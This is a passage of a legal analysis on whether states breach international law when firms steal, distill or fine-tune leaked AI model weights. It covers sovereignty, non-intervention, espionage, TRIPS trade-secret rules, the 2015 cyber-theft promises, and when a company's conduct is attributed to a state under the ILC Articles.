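Governments in all three camps accept the rule against intervention in another state's affairs. The International Court of Justice stated it in its *Nicaragua* judgment of 1986. An intervention is prohibited when it uses coercion on a matter that each state may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy.

State A can meet the first condition, since it is entitled to decide whether powerful models may leave the country. Coercion is harder to show. Austria defines it as an attempt to compel another state to change its behaviour. The African Union's definition is slightly broader and covers policies designed to restrain another state's will, even if they fail. F's theft does not compel State A to do anything, and F's queries clearly do not either.

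State A could find a better argument in *International Law in Future Frontiers*, a 2022 speech by Braverman, then the British Attorney General. She argued that coercion can be broader than forcing a specific decision, and includes depriving a state of "its freedom of control" over matters that are its to decide. State A could say that the theft took away its control over the spread of its models. But espionage defeats secrecy laws in the same way, so this reasoning would make almost all espionage intervention. Braverman wanted to avoid that result, and said that coercion separates intervention from the "routine and legitimate information-gathering" that states do. Her examples all involve disruption, such as disabled hospital computers, power cuts and blocked elections.

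International law has no general ban on spying either. Egan argued that custom cannot prohibit it as such, because most states collect intelligence abroad. The *Tallinn Manual* experts agreed, in a rule quoted in CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage*, but added that a spy's methods may be unlawful. Most of them also denied that espionage is a defence, so if entering the developer's network violates sovereignty, State B cannot excuse the entry as espionage.

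State A might reply that stealing a company's product to benefit a competitor is different from learning another government's plans. The two differ politically, but according to CCDCOE, the prevailing opinion among lawyers is that customary international law does not yet treat economic espionage differently from any other kind. The legal scholar Russell Buchan disagrees. Terry (2024), in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, challenges the more basic assumption that spying through a network is lawful if it does no damage. Terry never found this convincing, and thinks it very difficult to sustain now that the African Union has rejected it. Kurosaki agrees that custom seems to be moving that way, but points out that it depends on consistent practice, above all from the states most affected, rather than on a majority vote. Several of those states have large intelligence services to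 protect.

### Undisclosed information under TRIPS

Intellectual property is the one area where State A can point to a treaty. The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights, or TRIPS, binds every member of the World Trade Organization, including the United States and China. Article 39 requires members to protect what it calls undisclosed information, which is roughly what national laws call trade secrets. Information qualifies if

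- it is secret, meaning that people who normally deal with such information neither generally know it nor have ready access to it,
- it has commercial value because it is secret, and
- the person in lawful control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Owners of such information must be able to prevent others from disclosing, acquiring or using it without consent "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". A footnote explains that this includes at least breach of contract, breach of confidence and inducing someone to commit either. It also includes acquisition by third parties who knew that such practices were involved, or were grossly negligent in not knowing.

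Article 39 requires State B, as a lawmaker, to let foreign developers take legal action against companies that steal their secrets, not to guarantee that no company will steal them. State A therefore needs to show only that State B's laws or courts gave the developer no real way to stop F, not that State B ordered anything. This duty is narrower than the contested customary duty to prevent harm by private firms. If State B has a trade-secrets law and its courts hear the case fairly, it has met its duty under Article 39, even if the developer loses for lack of evidence.

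CCDCOE reports no international consensus that TRIPS protects trade secrets from a foreign state's spies. State A may therefore have a clearer TRIPS claim over theft by a private party than over theft by an intelligence service.

Model weights fit the definition well. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law*, a commentary from an Australian university, lists them among the parts of an AI system that clearly qualify, along with training data and optimisation techniques. Unlike the customary rules, Article 39 covers the use of a secret as well as its acquisition, so it applies to F's fine-tuning in Variant 1 as well as to the break-in.

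In Variant 3, F knows or ought to know that somebody leaked the weights, so the footnote covers it. It is less clear whether the weights are still secret. They may be if they were on an obscure site for an hour, but if thousands of developers have downloaded them, they are readily accessible to the people the definition refers to, and F can argue that there is no secret left to protect.

The argument over Variant 2 is also mostly about secrecy. Sokhansanj points out that anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary answers, which makes it hard to call them trade secrets. The Monash commentary compares Variant 2 to reverse engineering, where a competitor studies how a finished product behaves to work out how it functions. American courts allowed this for software in *Sega v. Accolade* and *Sony v. Connectix*. Breaching the terms of service does not make the answers secret. It may show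 that F acted dishonestly, but Article 39 prohibits dishonest ways of getting *undisclosed* information, and the developer discloses its answers to every paying customer.

State A's best response is that scale matters. One answer reveals little, but millions of answers, collected through coordinated accounts, may let F learn more about the model than any normal customer could. In *Compulife v. Newman*, an American appeals court allowed a trade-secrets claim over the mass scraping of insurance quotes that anybody could look up one at a time. Sokhansanj thinks the ruling does not extend to distillation, because the quotes came from a proprietary database and the plaintiff also alleged that the defendants had copied its code. A distiller receives newly written text, and there may be no underlying database for the answers to reveal. Sokhansanj would think differently if F had extracted the model's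 full hidden reasoning or its probabilities for each possible next word, but sees no evidence that real distillers have done so.

Copyright adds little to State A's case. TRIPS limits copyright to expression and excludes ideas, procedures and methods of operation. What a student model acquires from its teacher is closer to a method than to a text.

### The 2015 promises on commercial theft

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made a promise that seems much closer to the present dispute. They said that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property, including trade secrets and other confidential business information, to give its companies a competitive advantage. That November, in a passage that CCDCOE quotes, the G20 leaders affirmed that "no country should conduct or support ICT-enabled theft of intellectual property" for the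 same purpose (ICT is information and communications technology).

The 2015 promises were political. The American government published the bilateral one in a fact sheet, and the G20 included its own in a summit communiqué. An informal document can still be a treaty if its terms and circumstances show that the parties meant to bind themselves. The International Court of Justice held in 1994 that the signed minutes of a meeting between Qatar and Bahrain were a treaty on this basis. The United States would struggle to argue the same about the 2015 promises, because Egan listed the ban on commercial cyber theft among four norms that America promoted and said that all four "fall squarely in the voluntary, non-binding category". Egan added that such norms could become customary international law if states came to treat them as legally required, but on CCDCOE's account of prevailing opinion, the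 ban has not become custom.

The promise is also narrowly worded. A government breaks it by stealing or supporting theft, but not by knowing that a company steals and doing nothing. When the American agencies alleged in September 2026 that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the distillation campaigns, they therefore did not allege a breach. Beijing's general encouragement of distillation is probably not a breach either, because a government can promote a technique without supporting anyone's theft.

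If State B orders the theft in Variant 1 to help F compete, it breaks the promise about as clearly as a state could. In Variant 2 the two governments would argue about whether there was "theft" and whether the answers were "confidential", much as they would under TRIPS. The Strategist's *Economic espionage in the AI age demands new responses*, from an Australian policy institute, calls for governments to apply the G20 norm to AI without exceptions, but also acknowledges that existing intellectual property law was not made for distillation. In Variant 3 somebody else took the weights before State B or F did anything, so ordering the download does not obviously count as supporting a theft.

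### Kurosaki's paradox

Kurosaki argues that countries like the United States and Britain created this gap themselves, leaving their own model weights without clear legal protection. They now describe AI models and computing systems as strategic assets. But foreign intelligence services can copy weights without damaging a computer or coercing a government, so the copying itself would be unlawful only under the first camp's version of sovereignty. The United States and Britain have avoided that version because it would also make much of their own spying on foreign networks unlawful.

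Kurosaki is mainly concerned with what a victim state may do next. A state may take countermeasures only in response to an internationally wrongful act. Without such an act, the victim is left with *retorsion*, meaning unfriendly but lawful steps such as expelling diplomats, or with the plea of necessity, which requires a grave and imminent peril. Sanctions and indictments are still possible, but Kurosaki thinks they only penalize the theft after the event. Sanctions that allies each impose under their own laws do not amount to a joint finding that the theft was unlawful, which Kurosaki says they would need for any stronger collective response.

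The existing rules on force and intervention aren't enough to deal with copied weights, which fall under neither. Corn and Taylor (2017), one of whom was then a senior lawyer at US Cyber Command, found in *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber* that these rules do give a "reasonably clear framework" for operations serious enough to fall under them.

A better reply is that the United States loses little by leaving the gap open. Braverman stressed that a victim can always answer hostile cyber activity with sanctions, travel restrictions or exclusion from international groups, whether or not the activity was unlawful. American officials and analysts want to use much the same measures against Chinese laboratories. A stricter rule also might not stop many thefts. China has called for respect for sovereignty in cyberspace since 2015, yet Kurosaki acknowledges that it is still widely thought to be one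 of the most active intruders into foreign networks. The United States would give up some legal freedom in its own intelligence work in return for a right to countermeasures that it does not seem eager to use.

The stricter rule would also leave out most of the current dispute. It would cover a state breaking in to copy weights, but it would cover distillation only if using a false account counts as unauthorised access, and it would not cover a private firm acting for itself. On distillation, the reply therefore seems stronger than Kurosaki's argument. It is weaker when a foreign intelligence service steals weights, because the United States could punish the thief but, under its present position, could not easily say which rule the thief had broken. Kurosaki argues only that Washington can no longer put off deciding whether to adopt the stricter view.

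### The rules applied to the three variants

Every row of the table except the TRIPS row assumes that State B ordered everything F did, including the break-in in Variant 1. The TRIPS row assumes only that State B gives the developer no legal means of stopping F.

| Rule | Variant 1: stolen weights | Variant 2: distillation | Variant 3: leaked weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A's export law and the developer's terms (not international obligations) | Not breached | Not breached | Not breached |
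| Sovereignty, if any unauthorised access violates it | Breached | Arguable | Not breached |
| Sovereignty, if harmful effects are required | Not breached, unless the break-in does damage | Not breached | Not breached |
| Sovereignty, if there is no separate rule for cyberspace | Not breached | Not breached | Not breached |
| Non-intervention | Not breached, except on a very wide reading of coercion | Not breached | Not breached |
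| Espionage as such (no general prohibition) | Not breached | Not breached | Not breached |
| TRIPS Article 39 | Breached | Arguable | Arguable, depending on how far the leak has spread |
| The 2015 promises (political, not legal) | Breached as a promise | Arguable as a promise | Not breached |

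## When the firm counts as part of the state

A government that orders a company to copy a foreign model is unlikely to leave proof of the order. Under Articles 4 and 5 of the ILC Articles, State A does not need that proof if F is part of State B's government or was using governmental powers when it made the derivative. In either case, F's conduct counts as State B's own, no matter who decided on it.

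Governments generally accept that these rules apply online. In national statements collected in CCDCOE's *State responsibility*, Finland says the ordinary rules apply because states have made no special ones for cyberspace. Austria's list of actors whose cyber activity counts as a state's own includes bodies that are state organs in fact but not in law.

### State organs

Article 4 treats the conduct of any state organ as an act of the state. The International Law Commission reads "organ" broadly, to cover courts and legislatures as well as ministries, and local offices as well as national ones. Federal states are not exempt. When the International Court of Justice wanted to stop an execution in Arizona in 1999, it held that the United States was responsible for the actions of whichever authority was competent to act, and told the federal government to send the order to the governor.

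An organ's conduct also counts as the state's whether it is official or commercial. If a ministry's laboratory fine-tuned leaked weights to sell the result, the fine-tuning would count as an act of the state.

Domestic law is the usual guide to whether a body is an organ of the state, but the International Law Commission adds that a state cannot escape responsibility just by denying a body that status in its own law. In the United States, for example, Congress declared by statute that Amtrak, the national passenger railway, is not a government agency, but the Supreme Court held in 1995 that it is part of the government for First Amendment purposes. An international tribunal would not be bound by that ruling, but it could disregard the statute's label in the same way.

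A body with no official status can still be a de facto state organ if it depends completely on the state. The International Court of Justice applies this test very strictly. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the United States had paid, equipped and helped to direct the contras, a rebel force. The Court found no clear evidence that American control extended to "all fields" of the contras' activity, and refused to treat them as acting on America's behalf in general. In 2007 it considered whether the Bosnian Serbs had been de facto organs of Serbia, a question that *State Responsibility for Acts of Non State Actors* describes as one of complete dependence on one side and control on the other. Serbia's support had been vital to the Bosnian Serb army, but the army's leaders had disagreed with Belgrade over strategy and kept some real independence. The Court held that they were not organs, and said that such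 a finding must be exceptional.

An AI company that raises money from investors, chooses its own research and sells to the public is far below this threshold. A shell company might reach the threshold if a ministry set the company up, paid all its bills, staffed it with officials and made its decisions.

### Firms that exercise governmental powers

Article 5 applies to bodies outside the government, including private companies, that the state's law has empowered "to exercise elements of the governmental authority". The International Law Commission mentions security firms that guard prisoners and airlines that carry out immigration checks. State A does not need to show that State B controlled what the company did with its powers, because the company may have discretion of its own.

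The company must, however, have been using those powers at the time. In the Commission's example, a railway company has police powers. Its use of those powers is an act of the state, but its ticket sales and its purchases of trains are not. (Amtrak, which has its own police force, would fit the example well if it were not an organ.)

The Commission does not define governmental authority, because societies differ on what governments do. It suggests looking at what the powers are, how the law confers them, what they are for, and how far the company must account to the government for using them. It calls Article 5 "a narrow category". A law that merely permits an activity, or authorises citizens in general to do it, does not make them public authorities.

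### Acts beyond authority or against orders

Under Article 7, State B cannot defend itself by showing that it had forbidden what its laboratory did, if the laboratory is a state organ or a company with governmental powers and acted in its official capacity. The leading case is *Caire* (1929). Two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, failed, took him to their barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible, even assuming that the officers had defied their superiors' orders, because they had acted under cover of their rank and used means that it gave them.

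Purely private acts fall outside the rule. In *Mallén* (1927), an American official attacked a Mexican consul twice, first as a private person and then in abuse of his office, and the claims commission attributed only the second attack to the United States. By the same reasoning, if researchers at a military laboratory distill a foreign model on the laboratory's computers, the act is attributable to the ministry's state even if the ministry had banned it in writing. A researcher who distills the model at home for her own start-up acts privately. Cases in between are harder, such as a researcher who borrows the laboratory's computers overnight for private work. State A could cite *Caire* to argue for attribution, because the researcher used means that came with the job, but a tribunal would also ask whether she appeared to be doing the laboratory's work.

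### Why ownership is not enough

Neither article mentions share ownership. The International Law Commission's commentary on Article 5 says that the state's stake in a company's capital is not decisive. As the Commission explains elsewhere, international law generally respects the separate legal identity that national law gives to companies, unless the company is a mere device for fraud or evasion. The conduct of a state-owned company is therefore, on the face of it, the company's own. The Commission cites a case in which Iran's state oil company had in effect seized an American firm's property. The tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran on the basis of ownership, because there was no proof that Iran had used its ownership to direct the seizure.

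*Jan de Nul v. Egypt* (2008) shows how investment tribunals separate a company's public powers from its business. Belgian dredging companies had contracted with the Suez Canal Authority to widen and deepen part of the canal, and accused it of misleading them about the work. The tribunal found that the Authority was not an organ of the state. It had governmental powers, such as issuing rules on navigation and charging ships for passage, but had used none of them against the dredgers. In the tender and the contract, it had acted like any business trying to get a good price. Egypt was therefore not responsible for the Authority's conduct, and the companies lost.

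*Hamester v. Ghana* (2010) concerned the Ghana Cocoa Board, a public body that helped to regulate the country's cocoa trade. A German company that had a joint venture with the Board to process cocoa sued Ghana after a dispute with the Board over the price and supply of beans, and lost. The tribunal examined the Board's acts one at a time and found that those in dispute were commercial. It also held that acting for a public purpose was not enough to make an act attributable to the state. This matters for AI because a company can train a model to advance its government's industrial strategy without using any power that an ordinary company lacks.

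The United States and China disputed the same question at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The US Commerce Department had imposed countervailing duties, which are extra tariffs meant to offset foreign subsidies, on Chinese steel pipe, tyres and woven sacks. Under WTO rules, a subsidy must come from a government, a "public body", or a private body that one of them directs. The department argued that Chinese state-owned companies and banks were public bodies because the state owned them, and that they had subsidised manufacturers through cheap materials and loans. A WTO panel agreed. China appealed, partly on the basis of the ILC Articles.

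In *United States* (2011), the WTO Appellate Body reversed the panel and held that a public body must possess, exercise or be vested with governmental authority. It considered this test essentially the same as the one in Article 5. According to a trade-law newsletter from National Chengchi University in Taiwan, a complaining government can prove such authority with a statute that grants it, sustained and systematic practice, or evidence of the state's "meaningful control" over the entity and its conduct.

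IELP Blog's *The Appellate Body Report in DS379 (US-AD/CVD)* (2011) reports that the state-owned commercial banks were public bodies but the state-owned steelmakers were not. Although the state owned both, the Commerce Department had more evidence for the banks, including a Chinese statute that required them to lend under the guidance of state industrial policy.

The trade rule still reaches further in one respect than Article 5, which requires State A to show that the company was acting as a public authority in the particular instance. In a follow-up case in 2019, China argued that investigators must connect each sale or loan to a governmental function. The Appellate Body disagreed. In the passage quoted by Third World Network, it held that once an entity is a public body, its conduct is directly attributable to the state under the subsidy rules.

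### The tests applied to AI developers

The table assumes that each developer makes a derivative as part of its normal work, and that State A has no evidence of an order.

| Developer | Is the derivative the state's own conduct? | Fact that would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry or military laboratory | Yes, under Article 4 | The researcher acted purely privately |
| Public university | Depends on its status in law and practice | It answers to a military command, or it governs itself independently |
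| State-owned company | No | It depends completely on the state, or made the derivative while using a public power |
| Private firm with a state shareholder or party committee | No | The state used its shares or the committee to order the derivative |
| Firm under a defence contract | No | The contract gives it a public power, and it made the derivative in exercising that power |
| Firm with a statutory duty to help intelligence services | No | An agency used the statute to demand the derivative |

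Training a model on GPT-3.5's summaries, as a Chinese army unit did, is easy to attribute to China, and it would be as easy to attribute to the United States if the US Naval Research Laboratory did the same with a Chinese model's summaries. Attribution is harder for Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, which the Department of Energy owns but a private company runs under contract. Its weapons work is probably an exercise of governmental authority, but training a general-purpose model for chemists might not be.

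Universities are hard to classify because teaching and research are not obviously governmental, so the answer depends almost entirely on whether the university is a state organ. Take two distilled models, Alpaca from Stanford and Vicuna from Berkeley. Stanford is private, and its research is not American state conduct. Berkeley belongs to the University of California, which the state's constitution established and which American courts treat as an arm of California for some purposes. If an international tribunal also treated Berkeley as part of the state, the United States would be responsible for a student project there but not for a nearly identical one at Stanford. A tribunal might avoid this result by giving more weight to the university's independence in running its own affairs. Chinese public universities also have their own legal personality, but their party committees have formal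 authority over the president, which makes independence harder to argue. The National University of Defence Technology is part of the armed forces, so there is little doubt that it is a state organ.

Party committees inside private companies are weaker evidence. The Chinese Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation wherever three or more members work, and this includes the Chinese offices of some foreign companies. The Party is not formally the state, but a tribunal would very likely treat an order from its national leadership as coming from the state, because practice counts as well as law. It would be less likely to treat an order from a committee of the company's own employees that way. A committee shows that the Party has a channel into the company, but State A would still need evidence of what the Party communicated through it.

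State shareholders are no longer unique to China. In August 2025 the American government agreed to take about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main subsidiary in China and got a seat on its board. The Chinese stake may well carry more influence despite being smaller, which is one reason the percentage a state owns is a poor test of whether a firm counts as part of the state.

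The Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. A company does not become part of an army by supplying it with software, in America or in China. It would count as part of the state if a contract gave it a job such as intercepting foreign communications and it made the derivative while doing that job.

American politicians often cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. That law imposes a duty on everyone, which is nearly the opposite of what Article 5 requires, namely that the state give powers to particular bodies. American law also imposes duties, though on fewer companies and with a court involved. Under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, officials have directed communications providers to help collect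 foreigners' messages. A provider may be doing the state's work when it carries out such a directive, but it is working for itself when it trains a chatbot.

### Firm F's two businesses

Suppose now that State B owns 40 per cent of F, and that a statute of State B gives F the power to grant, refuse and withdraw the licences that companies must have to offer AI services. This is clearly governmental authority. If F refuses a licence to State A's developer, the refusal counts as an act of State B.

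F's commercial training run is still F's own conduct, whether F starts from stolen weights, distilled answers or a leaked file, because F uses no licensing power in any of these cases. This would be true even if State B owned all of F.

Suppose instead that F makes the derivative for its licensing office to use in screening applications. State A could argue that the training is part of the governmental work. The Commission's railway example suggests otherwise, because a railway company that buys trains is doing business even though its police will ride on them. F's decisions on applications would be acts of State B, but training the derivative probably would not be.

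State A has a much better case if F abuses its powers. Suppose the statute lets F ask applicants for test results, and F's licensing officers tell State A's developer to hand over its weights or stay out of the market. The officers have exceeded their authority, but they acted as licensing officers, so under Article 7 the demand is State B's act. If F's engineers then fine-tune the weights for a commercial product, the fine-tuning is still private conduct. But if the demand breached an obligation to State A, the damage that State B has to repair could include the loss the derivative caused.

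### Can the tests cope with a state that can steer any firm?

Critics of the WTO ruling argue that a formal test works only in countries where companies are really independent. According to a critique carried by WITA, a trade association in Washington, the test misses a "potentially vast number" of government-controlled entities and so favours non-market economies. Regulating for Globalization's *The Way the AB Has Approached WTO Case Law Is Not Helping* (2019) objects that state-owned companies are commercial by nature, so a test of governmental authority more or less excludes them from the agreement. Countries other than the United States also favoured a test based on government control. IELP Blog's *The Appellate Body and the Meaning of "Public Body"* (2011) quotes Argentina, Australia and Canada in support of one, while Saudi Arabia wanted a test based on governmental functions.

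*Chinese State-Owned Enterprises and WTO's Anti-Subsidy Regime* (Chiang, 2018) examines 45 American countervailing duty orders against China. It describes the state-owned companies and banks in them as policy instruments that the government directs to supply materials and loans to favoured industries. A government with that kind of influence may never need to put an order in writing. It could also keep its most useful companies formally private, which could help it avoid legal responsibility for what they do.

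But Chiang also concludes that state-owned companies can count as public bodies under the existing test, and later practice supports this. In May 2012 the US Commerce Department wrote a memorandum on how the Chinese state uses the companies it controls, which is among the exhibits in the 2019 WTO ruling. In that case China failed to overturn the department's findings that Chinese state-owned suppliers were public bodies. The department had lost in 2011, when it relied on ownership, but this time it presented evidence of how the state uses such companies. Regulating for Globalization suggests that the Appellate Body may have quietly corrected its mistake by introducing the idea of "meaningful control", but that idea was already in the 2011 report.

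Treating a firm's conduct as the state's because the state owns it would also cover much ordinary business. Norway would answer for Equinor, its majority state-owned oil company, whenever the company broke a contract abroad in a way that raised a treaty issue. Counting minority stakes would stretch responsibility even further. An Abu Dhabi state investment company invested in OpenAI in 2024, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic in 2025. Both governments would then answer for those companies' models, though nobody seriously thinks either government trained them.

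A test based only on the ability to steer companies would also be hard to confine to China. The American president can use the Defense Production Act to make companies put government orders first, and the government can use export controls to cut an AI developer off from chips or foreign customers. Under such a test, the United States would be responsible for whatever American laboratories did to Chinese models, even if no official knew about it.

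The critics' argument works better in trade law than it would here. Mistakenly finding that a steelmaker is a public body leads to an excessive tariff, but mistakenly finding that F is part of State B makes State B a wrongdoer and may expose it to countermeasures for something its government knew nothing about. That risk is a good reason to keep asking what the state did with its influence, but less of a reason to demand a signed order as proof. The WTO cases suggest that tribunals can accept evidence about how a whole system works without treating every company in it as the state.

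## When the state instructs, controls or adopts what the firm does

A company with no public powers can still act for its government on a particular occasion. Article 8 of the ILC Articles applies if the state instructed, directed or controlled the company's conduct, and Article 11 applies if the state later acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own. Under either article, State A must connect State B to the specific thing F did, and evidence of close ties between F and State B is not enough.

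### Instructions, direction and control

Article 8 of the International Law Commission's articles (2001) treats private conduct as an act of the state if the state instructed, directed or controlled the people who carried it out. According to the commentary in Crawford's *The International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility*, the three terms are alternatives, so State A needs to prove only one.

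Instructions are the simplest case. A government recruits private people to do a job for it without making them part of its official structure, for example as "volunteers" in a neighbouring country. The commentary cites the Black Tom case, in which German agents blew up a munitions depot in New York harbour in 1916, while the United States was still neutral. Article 8, unlike Article 5, does not require the job to be governmental in nature. If a ministry tells F to copy a model, State B cannot defend itself by arguing that copying models is ordinary commercial work.

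The commentary defines direction and control by reference to its remarks on Article 17, which deals with states that direct other states. Direction there means operational leadership, not incitement or suggestion. Control means dominating the conduct, so oversight or influence is not enough. Officials would be directing F's distillation if they told its engineers what to ask the teacher model and when to change proxies. They would be controlling it if they decided whether and how the work went ahead. In both cases, the state must have directed or controlled the specific operation, and the conduct complained of must have been an integral part of it.

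When a firm departs from a state's instructions, the Commission's test is whether the unauthorised conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. If State B instructs F to distill a model, and F's engineers instead break into the developer's network and take the weights, the break-in clearly goes beyond the mission. Using false accounts to distill the model would probably be incidental if the developer sold no access in State B, because F would then have no honest way to carry out the order. If officials had effective control of the whole operation, F's conduct would count as State B's even where F ignored particular instructions.

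### The contras and effective control

The strict reading of "control" comes from *Nicaragua* (1986). The International Court of Justice refused to treat the contras as an organ of the United States. It then considered a narrower claim, that the contras' alleged killings, kidnappings and torture of civilians were acts of the United States.

The Court found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the main contra force, and had selected its leaders. American advisers had planned some of the operations, or at least worked closely with those who did. The United States also provided the contras with intelligence on Nicaraguan troop movements and with aircraft to drop supplies.

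The Court held that even "preponderant or decisive" American participation in financing and equipping the contras, choosing their targets and planning their whole operation was not enough to attribute their acts to the United States. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. The Court reasoned that the contras could well have committed the abuses without American control.

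The CIA also paid a smaller group of Latin American operatives to mine Nicaraguan ports and attack oil installations. The Court did attribute their acts to the United States, because American agents had instructed and supervised the operatives or taken part in the attacks. The United States probably spent far more on the contras, but it had not told them to commit the abuses.

The Court dealt separately with a manual on psychological warfare that the CIA had written for the contras in 1983. The manual recommended "neutralizing" judges and security officials and hiring professional criminals for selected jobs. The Court held the United States responsible for encouraging violations of the laws of war, but did not attribute any resulting violations to it. The encouragement was itself unlawful because states have a duty not to encourage such violations, though they have no comparable duty not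 to encourage distillation.

F's case differs from the contras' because the distillation is itself the operation, whereas the contras could kill civilians during an operation that the United States supported for other reasons. State A could therefore meet the effective-control test by proving that officials planned and supervised the distillation campaign, without proving a separate order for each batch of queries. Proof that officials supervised F's research in general would not be enough.

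### *Tadić* and its rejection

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) took a different view in its appeal judgment against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes against civilians and prisoners. Some of the charges applied only in an international armed conflict, so the judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb forces were fighting on behalf of Yugoslavia. The prosecution argued that the *Nicaragua* test concerned the responsibility of states and was irrelevant to the trial of an individual. The ICTY (1999) held that the same test had to apply in both settings, but found the *Nicaragua* test unpersuasive.

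The judges argued that the law of attribution exists to stop states from acting through private people and then disowning them. They saw no reason to demand the same high degree of control in every case. For a lone individual or an unorganised group, they still required specific instructions or public approval after the event. For an organised group with a hierarchy, they required only *overall control*, because members of such a group normally obey its leaders. A state has overall control if it helps to plan and supervise the group's operations, in addition to financing and equipping it. The state is then responsible for what the group does, including acts the state never requested.

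The judges also claimed that their test fitted earlier practice better. In *Stephens*, a claims commission held Mexico responsible for a killing by an irregular auxiliary of its army without asking whether he had orders to kill. In *Yeager*, a tribunal held Iran responsible after revolutionary guards forced Americans to leave the country in 1979. But *Yeager* only weakly supports a general test of control. The guards were doing the work of police and customs officers while the regular authorities were barely functioning, and the International Law Commission treats the case as an example of Article 9, a separate rule for such emergencies.

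The International Law Commission was cautious about *Tadić*, noting in its commentary on Article 8 that the tribunal was trying individuals and had to decide which rules of war applied, not whether a state was responsible. The International Court of Justice (2007) went further in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, where Bosnia relied on *Tadić* to argue that the Srebrenica massacre was Serbia's act. The Court accepted that overall control might be a suitable test for whether a conflict is international, but rejected it for state responsibility. A state is responsible only for its own conduct, and in the Court's view overall control stretched the link between that conduct and the state's responsibility "almost to breaking point".

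Bosnia also argued that genocide called for a looser test because it consists of many separate acts. The Court replied that the rules of attribution do not change with the nature of the wrong unless states have agreed on a special rule. It found no proof that Serbia had instructed, directed or effectively controlled the killings, although it held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent them. Since the Court would not relax the test for genocide, a government is unlikely to persuade it to do so by arguing that copied AI models are dangerous.

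### Which test governs a company

Read literally, *Tadić* could cover an AI company. The judges described an organised group as having a structure, a chain of command, a set of rules and "the outward symbols of authority". Most companies have the first three, and a logo might count as the fourth. If the overall control test applied to F, and officials of State B funded its laboratory and sat on the committee that planned and supervised its research, any distillation in the laboratory would be State B's act, even if the committee did not know about it.

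The judges' examples were military units and armed bands, and the practice they relied on concerned military or paramilitary groups, so they probably did not have companies in mind. The International Law Commission's commentary deals with companies separately and starts from the position that they are independent of the state. Its test, which is much closer to effective control, would attribute a company's conduct to the state if the state used its ownership or control "specifically in order to achieve a particular result".

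Investment tribunals have mostly taken the same approach. In *Jan de Nul*, the tribunal said that Article 8 required both general control over the Suez Canal Authority and specific control over the act in dispute. In *EDF v. Romania* (2009), however, the tribunal attributed to Romania the conduct of a state-owned airport company and the national airline, because the government had used its position as owner to end a British company's contracts to run duty-free shops. The company, EDF, still lost because the tribunal found that Romania had not breached the investment treaty.

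In *Bayindir v. Pakistan* (2009), a third tribunal considered a decision by Pakistan's highway authority to end a Turkish company's contract to build a motorway. It observed that the degree of control required in cases of armed intervention does not always suit economic disputes. State A could quote this against State B but would not gain much, because the tribunal relaxed only the language of the test. It still relied on a government decision about the specific act, since Pakistan's government had expressly approved ending the contract.

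Governments have said little about how much control they require. In the national positions on cyber operations that CCDCOE collects, Austria refers to "direction or effective control". Denmark and others repeat the wording of Article 8, which does not include "effective". The United Kingdom refers to "the requisite degree of direction or control" without specifying the degree. A government that wants a lower threshold for companies would have to argue against the International Court of Justice's 2007 judgment.

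### From encouragement to an order

State B could be involved in F's derivative to different degrees. Suppose first that its industry ministry publishes a plan urging companies to distill large models into small, cheap ones, similar to what Reuters found in Chinese government papers. The plan does not make F's conduct attributable to State B, because F still decides whether to distill anything and which model to use.

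If State B also pays F a subsidy, that alone does not make F's acts attributable to State B. In *Nicaragua*, the Court did not attribute the contras' acts to the United States even while they depended on American money. State A might argue that State B could have stopped F at any time by threatening to withdraw the subsidy. The Court considered a similar argument, because a congressional committee had reported that the United States could control the contras only by ending its help. The Court called this a "potential for control" and wanted evidence that the United States had used it. Likewise, a government's power to close any company in its territory is not enough without evidence that it used that power to control the company.

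Supplying computing power is a form of equipping. If F trains its student model in a public data centre, the data centre's own conduct may well be an act of State B, but the data centre has only rented out computers. Staff who see what F is running know about the distillation but do not control it. State A would have a better case if officials gave F the computers on condition that it distill a particular foreign model, because the condition would in effect be an instruction.

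State A also cannot rely on a general rule against helping wrongdoers. Article 16 makes a state responsible for aiding an internationally wrongful act only when another state commits that act. F is a company, so a state is responsible for helping F only if the help breaches some other obligation. In *Nicaragua*, the Court held that arming and training rebels breached the rule against intervention. No comparable rule seems to prohibit lending processors to a company.

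A procurement contract for a named capability is a harder case. Suppose State B's army orders a model that can find software flaws as well as State A's controlled model, and F meets the requirement by distilling State A's model. The army specified the result, but F chose the method. According to the Commission, a state that gives lawful instructions to people who are not part of its organs does not generally assume the risk that they will carry out those instructions unlawfully.

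*Tadić* seems to contradict this. The judges imagined a government hiring a private detective to protect a foreign diplomat, and the detective seriously mistreating the diplomat instead. They thought the government would be responsible, by analogy with officials who exceed their powers. The two positions can be reconciled, because a government has its own duty to protect diplomats and cannot escape it by hiring someone else. State B has no duty to State A to build a model that finds software flaws, so the Commission's general rule is the better guide to the contract with F.

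The details of the contract could change this. If the contract required F to train on the answers of State A's model, the contracting state would have chosen the method. If it required F, which had never built anything similar, to deliver an equivalent of that model within six weeks, State A could argue that both sides knew F would have to train on the model's answers. A tribunal would still want to rule out innocent explanations, such as the army's procurement office being too optimistic about what F could build in that time.

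Suppose that State B's intelligence service steals the weights and hands them to F, which fine-tunes them. The theft and the hand-over are both acts of a state organ, so State A needs Article 8 only for the fine-tuning. If the service gave F the weights and let it do what it liked, it only equipped F. If it asked for a product in return, F was acting on instructions. A tribunal would probably suspect that it had asked, since intelligence services do not usually give away stolen goods without expecting something in return.

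Whether the fine-tuning was State B's act may matter less than it seems, because only the break-in could violate State A's sovereignty. State A could treat the derivative as a consequence of the theft and claim for the loss it caused.

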